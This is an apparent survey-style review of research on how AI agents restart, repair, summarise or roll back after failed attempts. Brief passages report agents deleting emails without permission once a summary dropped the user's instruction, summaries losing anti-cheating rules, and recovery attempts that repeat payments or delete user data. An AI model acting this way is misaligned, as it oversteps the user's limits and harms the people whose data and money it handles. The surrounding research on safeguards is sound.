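A blank restart solved 20.2% of the tasks whose runs would have failed, but failed on 27.5% of the tasks whose runs would have succeeded. Across all runs, the gain was about 4.6 percentage points and the loss about 4.4, so the overall success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Offering the new run the old run's code edits raised it to 71.8%. The 20.2% is also far below the agent's usual success rate, which is further evidence that failed runs tend to be on hard tasks.

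Carrying on has the clearest advantage when the work is nearly right. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) studied small, nearly working programs for AI chips. One targeted debugging run fixed more of them than three rounds of rewriting from scratch, and used 78 to 88% fewer tokens per success. The debugging agent did have a limited form of rollback, since it kept its best version and returned to it after two attempts in a row without improvement.

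Other failures leave little worth repairing. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), at most 16% of a model's failed solutions had a correct part before the first identifiable error. In the rest, either the first step was wrong or no single equation was false, so repairing them meant solving the whole problem again.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, describes this trade-off mathematically. An agent should repair a plan when the damage is shallow and make a new one when it is deep, with the threshold depending on how the steps rely on one another. If one of n steps chosen at random breaks, the average number of steps the agent has to recheck is

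1 + R/n,

where R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. For ten steps in a single chain, that is 5.5. For two separate chains of five, it is 3. A wrong diagnosis at the start of a debugging conversation is worse than this average, because everything after it may depend on it.

Tewari also accounts for the disruption of changing a plan that other people rely on. If a user has already reviewed half of a design, keeping a slightly worse version may be better than replacing it. When even a new plan is worth less than the alternatives, the agent should give up the goal or hand the problem to a person. Tewari checked these results by computation but did not test them on working agents.

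### Failures that a restart cannot fix

Restarting won't help if the request itself is wrong. Suppose the carrier in the date example really did start delivering a day earlier, and the test still expects the old date. A fresh run told to make the outdated test pass would either fail again or break a working program. The assistant should question the request before trying again. It should do the same if the user's constraints contradict one another, since even a clean summary would carry the contradiction into the new conversation.

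A restart also can't supply a fact that only the user has, such as a delivery schedule that the carrier sent by email. Kiecker and colleagues showed how much missing information can matter when they ran the same code-writing tool with and without the tests in its first prompt. The first repair increased the number of solved tasks by only 4.6% when the prompt included the tests, but almost tenfold when it didn't, because the model could then learn from the test results what the code had to do. Repeating the original prompt would have left that information out again. If only the user has the missing information, the assistant has to ask for it, and the answer may make a restart unnecessary.

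The hardest case to recognise is a blind spot that the new run shares with the old one. Ye and colleagues retried each of GPT-5.4 mini's 181 failures five times, once with the original prompt alone and four times with different records of the failed attempt. If the retries had been independent, about 19 failures would have remained unsolved after all five, and about one would have been solved every time. Instead, 63 were never solved and 17 were solved every time, so the outcome depended heavily on the bug. Some of the 63 may have been too hard for the model within its limit of eight responses per attempt.

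A blind spot doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) examined one group of failures by a small model on questions about code. Ordinary retries fixed 28.6% of them, self-debugging fixed 22.4%, and another method fixed 57.1%. On school maths problems, by contrast, ordinary retries fixed 95.2% of an even smaller model's failures.

Each failed restart makes it more likely that the model has a blind spot for the task. In the earlier illustration, where the model could solve 57% of tasks, the chance that it can solve a given task falls to 29% after one failure and 11% after two. A second restart therefore needs a better reason than the first, such as a new fact from the user, a different model, or an instruction to rule out the old diagnosis before changing any code.

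## What should a restarted conversation keep?

If the assistant in the date example restarts after the third patch, it has to decide what to carry into the new context. Copying the whole conversation would bring the time-zone diagnosis along. With an empty context, the assistant would lose the user's instruction about public functions and the record of three failed patches, so it might blame time zones again.

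A simple probability model in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) favours keeping nothing. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p_0 in a clean context and p_1 in one that contains a failed attempt. Its chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p_0)^K

if it clears the context before each attempt, and

1 − (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)^(K−1)

if it doesn't. With the paper's values for a set of software problems, 0.761 and 0.113, three attempts succeed 98.6% of the time with clearing and 81.2% without. But the model assumes that every fresh attempt is as likely to work as the first, which was not the case for the real bugs that Ye and colleagues studied.

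Restarting from a blank context can also repeat the failure. *Feedback That Backfires* points out that deleting a failed step restores the context that led to it, so an agent that always takes its most likely action will take the same one again. The new context therefore has to differ from the old one, but adding only the failed action isn't enough, because small models tend to copy it. A restart could instead add a clearer statement of the task or a note of what the failure ruled out.

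### When the user's messages are enough

Assistant omission keeps only the user's messages, so it suits self-contained turns. Most turns in the date conversation are self-contained, since the user supplied both the error and the constraint. If the user then wrote "undo the second change", that turn would be referential, because only the assistant's messages show what the second change was.

Tools create a harder kind of referential turn, which *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* calls stateful. A customer-service agent may have looked up an account and tested a phone's connection. The results appear only on the agent's side of the context, so deleting that side removes the agent's only record of what it has already checked.

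The paper's method, AC3, is an attempt to handle both kinds of turn. Before the assistant replies, a separate model, the analyser, examines the conversation in two steps:

1. It reads only the user's messages and the system message (the developer's standing instructions), and writes one up-to-date statement of the task. Its prompt tells it to preserve details such as numbers and constraints, let later messages override earlier ones, and add no assumptions.
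2. It compares the assistant's work with that statement, and lists what is right and what conflicts with it.

In the date example, the first step would produce something like "fix the failing test without changing the public functions". The second might produce a note that the user never mentioned time zones.

The harness then edits the context with one of three operators. Augment corrects in place by adding the analysis to the existing conversation. Reset restarts the conversation with a handoff summary, which contains the task statement, the list of correct work and the user's latest message. Rewrite has a model write a new context from the conversation and the analysis. Reset and Rewrite act only when the analyser detects a problem. The default version, Gated Reset, also leaves the first turn or two alone and resets a conversation at most three times.

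### From self-contained to stateful tasks

The researchers first tested AC3 on four of the tasks from Laban and colleagues' study, where the user's messages contain the whole task. They replayed stored conversations and had GPT-5-mini regenerate only the last reply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Full context | Assistant omission | Gated Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
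| Code | 15.8 | 73.7 | 64.4 |
| Database queries | 4.0 | 32.0 | 38.7 |
| Tool calls | 34.8 | 82.6 | 61.3 |

The Gated Reset figures are averages of three runs. The rise from 15.8% to 64.4% on code is based on only 19 problems, and it is large partly because the researchers had selected conversations that the model usually got wrong. On all 100 code problems, Reset raised the score from 83% to 92%. On all 107 database problems, it raised the score from 56.1% to 75.7%, compared with 69.2% for assistant omission. The maths gain may come from the analyser supplying the answer rather than from a cleaner context. In a larger set of maths conversations, 47% of the analyser's outputs already contained the answer, and there was no gain on the others.

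The evidence is weaker for real conversations, where many turns refer back to earlier ones. On WildChat logs, GPT-5-mini as judge preferred AC3's replies to those from either the full context or assistant omission in 72 to 92% of comparisons. But when three other models judged one set of replies, all three preferred assistant omission to Reset.

One of these conversations, which the researchers chose because it was favourable, shows what a good rebuild can do. A user trying to build a Java program reported "still getting" the same error after following the assistant's advice. With assistant omission, the model suggested steps the user had already taken. With the full context, it continued its earlier line of diagnosis. After Gated Reset, it explained that the build tool might be using a different copy of Java from the one the user had checked, and it didn't repeat the old steps.

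AC3 did not help on stateful tasks. In tau2-bench, a simulated customer has a phone problem and the agent runs diagnostic tools to solve it. Three models each attempted 19 of these tasks three times, and the table shows the percentage they solved.

| Assistant's model | Full context | Assistant omission | Gated Reset | Augment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
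| Kimi K2.6 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 71.9 | 57.9 |

With assistant omission, the agents lost every test result and repeated their lookups until they ran out of steps. No AC3 operator beat the full context. Gated Reset's deficit could be due to chance, but Augment was significantly worse for all three models. There may also have been little pollution to remove. One of the researchers read 11 failures by GPT-5-mini with the full context and attributed only one to pollution. In most of the others, the agent either ran out of turns or never tried the right fix.

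### Misled reviewers

AC3's first step hides the assistant's messages from the analyser. Most of the benefit disappeared when the analyser could read the whole conversation while writing the task statement. The table shows results for Augment on the same difficult problems.

| What the analyser read when stating the task | Maths | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
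| Whole conversation | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No analysis | 60% | 16% | 4% |

On maths and code, a misled analyser gave worse results than no analyser. It wrote the assistant's misreading into the task statement, and the second step then judged the assistant's work against that statement. Doing the whole analysis in one step was less harmful, scoring 55% on maths and 21% on code.

Telling the analyser to ignore the assistant's ideas didn't solve the problem. In another test, the analyser had instructions to list which requirements came from the user, label the assistant's interpretations as hypotheses, and use only the user's requirements. Augment then scored 40% on maths and 13% on code, compared with 80% and 40% when the analyser couldn't read the assistant's messages. These are single runs on at most about 20 problems, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain, but the direction was the same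 on every task.

Other results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the clean task statement. In one run, the statement alone scored 63% on code and 40% on database queries, compared with 53% and 32% for the full two-step analysis. The researchers also identified 66 suitable passages in the assistant's messages. Reset kept only five, and none of the passages that had measurably helped the model answer. AC3 therefore does little to separate the assistant's good work from its bad work. It mostly discards both and starts again from the user's request.

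This is a serious limitation for referential turns. The analyser needs the assistant's draft to identify what "sentence 2" refers to, but reading the draft may lead it to repeat the assistant's mistakes. AC3 relies on its second step to carry over such material, and the researchers haven't measured how well the first step works when the user refers to something only the assistant wrote. A sensible compromise would be to copy the draft or tool result into the new context unchanged, without the reasoning around it.

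### Finding the wrong inference

Selective repair makes the opposite assumption, that most of the old conversation is sound. Morosini and colleagues built a system called Loci to find the part that is wrong. In their example of the misread departure time, Loci runs when the traveller refuses a flight. For every other flight the traveller might want, it identifies which recorded inferences would have to be wrong for the traveller to want that flight.

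Each inference has an assumed reliability ρ, say 0.9. A candidate flight x gets a weight from each inference i:

L_i(x) = ρ if x fits the inference, and 1 − ρ if it doesn't.

This is the simplest version, which treats all misreadings as equally likely. If no flight is more likely than another at the outset, the belief b(x) that the traveller wants flight x is the product of its weights, divided by the sum of these products over all the remaining flights. The probability that inference i excluded the right flight is then

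c_i = the sum of b(x) over all the flights that inference i rules out.

Suppose the assistant has recorded that the flight should leave before 6 p.m., be non-stop and cost under $300. It proposes the only flight that meets all three conditions, but the traveller refuses it, which leaves four other flights.

| Flight | Departure, stops and price | Conditions it breaks | Product of weights | Belief |
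|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 p.m., non-stop, $250 | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.321 |
| C | 8 p.m., non-stop, $280 | Time | 0.081 | 0.321 |
| D | 2 p.m., one stop, $200 | Stops | 0.081 | 0.321 |
| E | 9 p.m., non-stop, $400 | Time and price | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.036 |

The products add up to 0.252, and dividing each by this total gives the beliefs. The time condition rules out B, C and E, so the probability that it is wrong is (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252, or 68%. The probability is 32% for the stops condition and 4% for the price condition. These probabilities add up to more than 100% because more than one inference can be wrong at once.

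Loci starts with the most suspect inference and compares the probability that it is wrong with two thresholds. It keeps the context as it is if the probability is below the lower threshold, removes the inference without asking if it is above the upper one, and checks with the user if it is in between. With thresholds of 20% and 80%, chosen here for illustration, it would ask whether the traveller wants to leave before 6 p.m. When the traveller says no, Loci removes the condition.

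If the system also used that answer to revise its beliefs, it would drop flight D, which only made sense if the time condition was right. The probability that the stops condition is wrong would fall to zero, and the probability that the price condition is wrong would be 0.009 / 0.171, or about 5%. The system would keep both conditions, and the traveller would have answered one question instead of repeating all three requirements. Morosini and colleagues did not make this revision after a "no" in their main experiments, because it would have given away the correct answer in a game of yes-or-no questions.

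### Why a blank restart is sometimes cheap

Morosini and colleagues measured how many more interactions (questions, checks or wrong guesses) the assistant needed after its first failure. Their first test was 20 Questions, in which the assistant has to identify a hidden item, such as an animal, by asking yes-or-no questions. In one version, they planted misreadings at rates from 10 to 50% per question. In another, Llama 3.1 8B played both roles and made its own mistakes. They also used dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which people look for hotels, restaurants and attractions. The table compares a blank restart with three ways of using Loci's probabilities.

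| Test | Blank restart | Loci, always checking | Loci, always removing | Loci, using both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, planted errors | 63.76 | 12.04 | 30.18 | 9.99 |
| 20 Questions, natural errors | 41.84 | 11.97 | 11.10 | 8.14 |
| MultiWOZ | 3.17 | 3.22 | 2.13 | 2.63 |

In 20 Questions, restarting took about six times as many interactions as selective repair. In MultiWOZ, restarting took only about half an interaction more and was the strongest method that didn't use Loci.

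The main reason is that the assistant in 20 Questions could misread the answers again after restarting. Identifying one of 27 animals takes about five yes-or-no questions. If the assistant misreads each answer with probability 0.1, it gets through five questions without an error 59% of the time. If the probability is 0.5, it does so about 3% of the time. As the planted error rate rose from 10% to 50%, the average number of interactions rose from 16.4 to 122 with restarting, and from 6.3 to 14.8 with repair using both thresholds.

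In MultiWOZ, the assistant could ask directly about a requirement such as price or area, and it always understood the answer. The original conversations were also short, averaging 2.5 turns that introduced requirements. Restarting therefore took about 3.2 interactions at every error rate. Removing suspect inferences without checking them took the fewest interactions, because asking again took only slightly more interaction than checking.

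A restart takes little extra work, then, when the lost information is easy to recover and the assistant is unlikely to repeat its mistake. The second condition is doubtful in debugging, where a fresh model may overlook the same problem as the old one. However, the restarts in these tests kept only the fact that the rejected guess was wrong. An assistant that copied the user's requirements into a handoff summary wouldn't have to ask for them again. Morosini and colleagues didn't test that kind of restart, so their figures don't show how it would compare with selective repair.

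Llama 3.1 8B recovered more slowly when it had to find its own misreadings. Recovery took 21.2 interactions when it ranked the suspect inferences itself and checked them in that order, compared with 12.5 when Loci did the ranking. This agrees with the result for AC3's misled analyser, although a stronger model might do better.

Loci needs a finite list of everything the user might want, and the right answer has to be on it. That is realistic for flights in a database but not for the possible causes of a bug. If nobody has listed "out-of-date data file" as a cause, evidence can't raise its probability. Morosini and colleagues suggest having a model propose candidates during the conversation, including some that contradict the assistant's interpretation, but they haven't tried this. They also assume that users don't change their minds. If a traveller refused a flight because their plans had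 changed, Loci would treat earlier inferences as suspect even though they were correct when the assistant made them.

### What summaries carry over and what they lose

Most requests to an assistant don't come with a complete list of possible intentions, so a written summary is the more general tool. But asking the model to summarise the conversation faithfully did worse than keeping the full conversation. AC3 tested this on the 107 database problems, where faithful summaries scored 48 to 53%, compared with 56.1% for the full context and 75.7% for Reset. In 340 summaries, the model didn't flag any errors by the assistant. A faithful summary of the date conversation would say that the assistant is fixing a time-zone bug, and the next model would continue fixing it.

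Asking an agent to explain its failure may not help either. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a visual puzzle about unscrewing bolts wrote an account of what they had done, what had gone wrong and what to try next, then used it after a restart. All 24 accounts attributed the failure to the agent's execution or to what it could observe. In 15, the agent planned to continue or retest its previous idea, and none of the 24 contained a different plan. These were puzzles on a screen rather than conversations, but the accounts show that an agent can keep a bad framing even when asked to reflect on its failure.

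Summaries can also lose information that is still valid. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied the summaries that coding agents write when their context fills up. It extracted 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real coding sessions and checked which ones appeared in the next summary. The summaries omitted only 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what not to touch. In the date example, the instruction to leave the public functions alone belongs to the last group.

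A likely reason is that the model writes down what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the prohibitions. It can also work out many features from the files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The loss grows when agents summarise repeatedly. In another test by the same researchers, the task included three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary and the older GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, so better models may reduce the problem.

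An agent may disobey an instruction that its summary leaves out. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before summarising, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13, so keeping a constraint doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it.

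Across Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints, far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found for all constraints in real sessions. The gap is probably because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and inserted constraints into long contexts that had little to do with them. Their remedy is useful at either retention rate. A separate extractor collects the user's constraints, and the harness adds them to the finished summary. This kept more than 90% of constraints, while just telling the summarising model to look for them kept less than 40% in long chats.

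### Writing the handoff summary

Notes from an earlier attempt can save a lot of work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 software problems and had a second agent take over. The second agent received either the files alone or the files with one of three records, which were the complete log of earlier actions, a free-form summary, and structured notes with fixed fields. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, followed by the median number of actions and tool results.

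| Second agent's model | Files only | Complete log | Free-form summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Both kinds of notes reduced the work by 20 to 46%, but they clearly raised the success rate only for Devstral. The complete log did best, though it made the first prompt about nine times as long as the notes did. It would also be the riskiest choice for a restart after a misreading, because it contains all the old reasoning. KC and Budathoki interrupted agents at fixed points, whether or not the agents had gone wrong, so their results are better evidence about saving effort than about recovering from a bad diagnosis.

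Their analysis of failures is more directly useful. Some notes described the work in general terms but left out an exact test command or warning that the second agent needed. In other cases, the second agent trusted the first agent's interpretation too much and continued with an unproductive approach. The prompts therefore told the second agent to treat the notes as historical evidence, take the requirements from the original task and check important claims against the files.

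The structured notes also separated facts from opinions. Software filled in the changed files, the latest test command and its result directly from the records, while a model wrote the fields on its understanding of the problem, remaining uncertainty and recommended next action. Ye and colleagues similarly separated a digest of failing tests and error lines, produced by fixed rules, from a lesson in which the model names a suspected cause. The facts are safer to carry over, because a suspected cause may be the mistake the restart is meant to remove.

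Together, these studies suggest writing the summary in three parts. The goal and constraints should come only from the user's messages, the evidence should come straight from logs and files, and the assistant's own theories should be labeled unconfirmed. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in conversations with people. For the date example, the summary might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
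|---|---|
| Goal | Fix the failing delivery-date test |
| Constraint | Do not change the program's public functions |
| Evidence | For an order placed on 1 March, the test expects 4 March and the program gives 3 March; the exact test command and full error follow |
| State of the files | All three patches are still in the code, and a second test has failed since the first patch |
| Failed attempts | Two conversions to universal time, in different functions, and one fixed time zone in the settings; the program still gives 3 March |
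| Unconfirmed | That time zones have anything to do with the bug |
| Not yet checked | The data that the calculation reads, including the carrier's delivery times |
| Next step | Trace where the number of delivery days comes from before editing any code |

The entry on failed attempts describes the patches but leaves out their code, because a model might copy it, as the models in Verma's experiment often did. The entry on what nobody has checked is the most likely to lead to the real cause. The assistant can write it without suspecting the data file, just by comparing the files the calculation uses with the files it has opened.

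## How can an agent start again after its actions have changed something?

A restart gives the assistant a clean context but doesn't change the user's files. In the date example, all three time-zone patches would still be in the code. After the restart, the assistant would find a fixed time zone in the settings and could easily mistake it for the user's choice. It would also find a second failing test, and nothing in its context would show that the first patch broke it.

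Restoring the files while keeping the old conversation causes the opposite problem. The assistant's context would still describe three patches that no longer exist and a failure in the second test, which the assistant might try to fix even though the test now passes. A rollback therefore has to return the context and the files to the same moment, so the harness has to save both together. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these saved pairs aligned checkpoints.

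### An agent that chooses its own checkpoint

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint every time the agent calls the model. One added tool lets the agent list up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. Another lets it pick a checkpoint to return to and write a note on what it has learned. The harness restores the files and messages from that checkpoint and adds the note. It takes the results of earlier tool calls from a log instead of running the commands again, so the commands don't take effect twice.

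The researchers tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in order whenever the agent submits its work. The program reports only the first requirement that the work fails, and the run ends after five failures in a row on the same requirement. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did with parts of AgentRewind removed.

| What happens after a failure | Tasks solved |
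|---|---|
| The agent carries on, with no rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewinding restores files and conversation, and adds a note | 87.8% |
| Rewinding restores only the files, and adds a note | 65.9% |
| Rewinding restores only the conversation, and adds a note | 43.9% |
| Rewinding restores both, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the conversation was much worse than never rewinding. The files still contained the agent's later edits, but the conversation no longer showed them. Rewinding without a note was also worse than never rewinding, presumably because the agent repeated attempts it no longer knew had failed.

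The researchers also tested a full restart, which reset the files and context to their starting state and gave the new attempt the checker's feedback on earlier attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.0, in the last row, is an existing set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Tasks and model | Carry on | Full restart | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
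| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

Restarting helped on MettleBench but hurt on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The restarted agent received none of its earlier findings, so a better handoff summary might have narrowed the gap with AgentRewind.

One MettleBench task shows why going back partway can be better than starting over. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomy files, catalogue images, and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. When the agent carried on after each failure, it repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. It tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't match the originals. Restarting brought the originals back but discarded the library repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, went back to just before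 it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, and finished the task.

The most direct comparison started from 50 runs that had already failed. Given identical copies of the files and context, the agent rescued 8% of them by carrying on and 30% by using AgentRewind. These results probably overstate the benefit for everyday work, because many MettleBench tasks include operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, the checker told the agent whenever its work was wrong, and the agent had no limit on steps or tokens.

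### When, where and what

In AgentRewind, the agent decides whether to go back, where to go back to and what to remember. An agent that has misread its task may make all three decisions badly. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives these decisions to separate calls to the same model, a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection.

The decision on when to roll back belongs to a reviewer. The agent can ask for a review by giving a reason, and the harness also schedules reviews. The reviewer reads the task, the agent's recent work and the lessons from earlier attempts, then decides whether to continue or roll back. Its instructions favour continuing, and tell it to check first whether a failed action only needed some earlier step. If the agent continues, the reviewer also gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next scheduled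 review:

L = 4 + (1 − ρ)(8 − 4).

An urgency of 0.75 leads to another review after five steps.

A selector then chooses where to resume. It first finds the stretch of work that probably contains the cause of the failure. Within that stretch, it looks for the latest checkpoint before the cause appears, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible. In the date example, that checkpoint would come after the assistant had read the error but before it blamed time zones. Going back only to just before the third patch would leave the time-zone diagnosis and two patches in place.

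The last decision is what to keep. The harness stores a memory outside the checkpoints, so a rollback doesn't erase it.

| Part of the memory | In the date example |
|---|---|
| The task | Fix the failing test without changing the public functions |
| Facts about the environment | How to run the test, and what date it expects |
| Results that earlier attempts reached | None, because no patch changed the date |
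| Why the last attempt failed, and under what conditions | Two conversions to universal time and a fixed time zone left the result at 3 March |

The memory leaves out claims about the current state. For example, "A second test is failing" was true only while the first patch was in the code, so the agent shouldn't keep that claim after the rollback. The agent should recheck any observation that depended on an action the rollback has undone.

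### How much the method gains

Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and GAIA (questions that require searching the web and working with files). The table shows the average success rate across the three.

| Model | No recovery method | Best method they compared | Rollback-Induced Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
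| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 43.91% | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 62.86% | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 73.50% | 76.54% |

The new method's largest gain over the best alternative was 6.57 percentage points, with DeepSeek-V3. For that model, every other recovery method did worse than no recovery method at all. One of them, an earlier rollback method, averaged only 47.72%. On ScienceWorld, it rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the new method, so rolling back more often evidently doesn't help in itself.

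To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on 271 ScienceWorld tasks.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 31.4% | 70.1% |
| Lessons without rollback | 33.9% | 75.6% |
| Rollback without lessons for the agent | 35.4% | 74.2% |
| Lessons, always returning to the start | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Full method, but reviews only when the agent asks | 34.3% | 73.4% |
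| Full method | 36.7% | 79.7% |

With the larger model, the agent scored four points lower when it returned to the start than when it kept the lessons without rolling back. One likely reason is that it had to repeat good work, since it averaged 49 steps per task, compared with 32 without rollback. For the smaller model, most of the differences are too small to rank the versions, because one point is fewer than three tasks.

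With Qwen3.8-27B, the full method took 39 steps and about 11 extra model calls per task. A version that kept the lessons but did not roll back took about 10 extra calls, so most of the extra calls come from reviewing the work.

A wrong lesson can survive a rollback and spoil the next attempt. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, which filled its only free hand, and every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed these failures to the objects, and the memory came to include the claim that the agent couldn't pick up the cloth. The first three rollbacks returned to points where the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth returned to a point before it picked up the towel, but the agent picked it up again, and the memory still contained the false claim about the cloth. The run failed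 after nine rollbacks.

Like AC3's misled analyser, the reviewer reads the agent's work and may write a bad framing into the memory.

### A monitor that decides for the agent

*DUPLEX* (Deng, Deng et al., 2026) takes the decision away from the agent. The system repairs software in three stages (reproducing the bug, fixing it and cleaning up the code), each with its own context. Every five steps, a separate model call judges the last 15. It lets the agent continue by default and can order a rollback only if the agent is stuck in a loop of repeated errors, has drifted from the task for some time or has damaged the source code without repairing it.

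The harness saves the code in Git, a version-control program, after every step. The monitor picks an earlier step, and the harness returns both the code and the conversation to it. The monitor also advises the agent on how to proceed. The monitor might still miss an old misreading. If the agent had wrongly blamed time zones 20 steps earlier, the monitor would see only the work that followed from that diagnosis.

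With the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, DUPLEX solved 65.4% of 500 real software problems, while a simple agent on the same model solved 55.4%. Rollback accounts for little of this gain, because the system still solved 63.0% without the monitor, or 12 fewer problems. In a version without communication between the stages, removing the monitor raised the number solved from 313 to 315. The full system cost about $1.01 per problem.

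| System | Who decides to roll back | Who picks the checkpoint | Who writes the lessons or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | A reviewer, sometimes at the agent's request | A selector | The reviewer and another model call |
| DUPLEX | A monitor | The monitor | The monitor |

The researchers tested the three systems on different tasks and models, so their results don't show which division of labour is best. AgentRewind relies most on the agent's judgement, and a model may gain little from a rewind tool until it has been trained to use one. All three systems roll back without the user's approval.

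### What a rollback cannot undo

These systems work because they control nearly everything the agent changes. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are simulators, so Yu and colleagues could restore them by resetting and then replaying the actions they wanted to keep. Replaying a real payment would send the money twice. AgentRewind restores one folder of files, and DUPLEX restores one code repository. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that a rollback doesn't undo the effects of requests to outside services. It also doesn't undo changes to programs running outside the folder.

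Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly. The agent must have a full record of the earlier state and be able to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A deleted database record can meet all three if the agent has a copy and permission to restore it. A sent email fails the last condition. They also sort actions into five classes and suggest how freely an agent should take each kind.

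| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable, at a known and limited cost | Creating a database table that the agent can delete again | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to a file | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Never act without authorisation |

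The name of an action doesn't always determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts, then reopened them. Drafts in a plain text box were recovered in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three. An agent filling in a web form therefore can't assume that going back will restore what the user typed.

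Restoring an old copy can also destroy someone else's work. In the same study, the agent edited a file, another person changed a different paragraph, and the harness then restored the agent's saved copy, which erased the other person's change every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when the agent and the other person had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. None of the tests of the three rollback systems included another person working on the same files. In the date example, the user might well have edited the settings while the assistant was writing patches.

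An agent may be able to refund a payment, but the customer has still been charged. After a rollback, the agent might also pay again because it no longer has a record of the first payment. In a simulation reported in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials when they were restored to a checkpoint from before it, and never when they were not restored.

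Repeated actions are also common when an agent simply tries again. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code had changed something in a simulated app, usually a shopping app, and then failed partway through. They estimate that 24.6% of the recovery attempts did further harm. Of the 30 harmful attempts in their sample, 20 repeated an earlier action, 4 deleted the user's data and 6 made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the harm remained at the end of the run.

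A service can prevent duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models and found that making keys available for every action reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 28% to 4%. Trofimov and Novikov saw no benefit in a pilot with one small model, which gave the repeated action a new key. A rollback makes that mistake more likely if the old key was only in the discarded context. The harness should therefore keep the keys, and a log of all outside actions, where a rollback can't erase them.

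Better planning can also reduce the damage. *Revisable by Design* (2026) recommends putting off irreversible steps. An agent that drafts an email early but sends it last can still revise everything it did in between.

### What the agent owes the user

A rollback changes the user's files, so the assistant should treat it like any other action. If it is only removing its own patches from files that nobody else has edited, it could reasonably roll back first and then tell the user. If the user has edited those files since the checkpoint, the assistant should ask first. Saving the current files before restoring the old ones would make the rollback reversible.

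Before approving a rollback, the user should know which changes will disappear, which work will remain and which effects the assistant can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a dialog that provides much of this information for agents that operate apps. It previews the steps the system would restore and marks the effects the system can't automatically compensate for. In the date example, the assistant would list the three patches and any of the user's edits that overlap with them.

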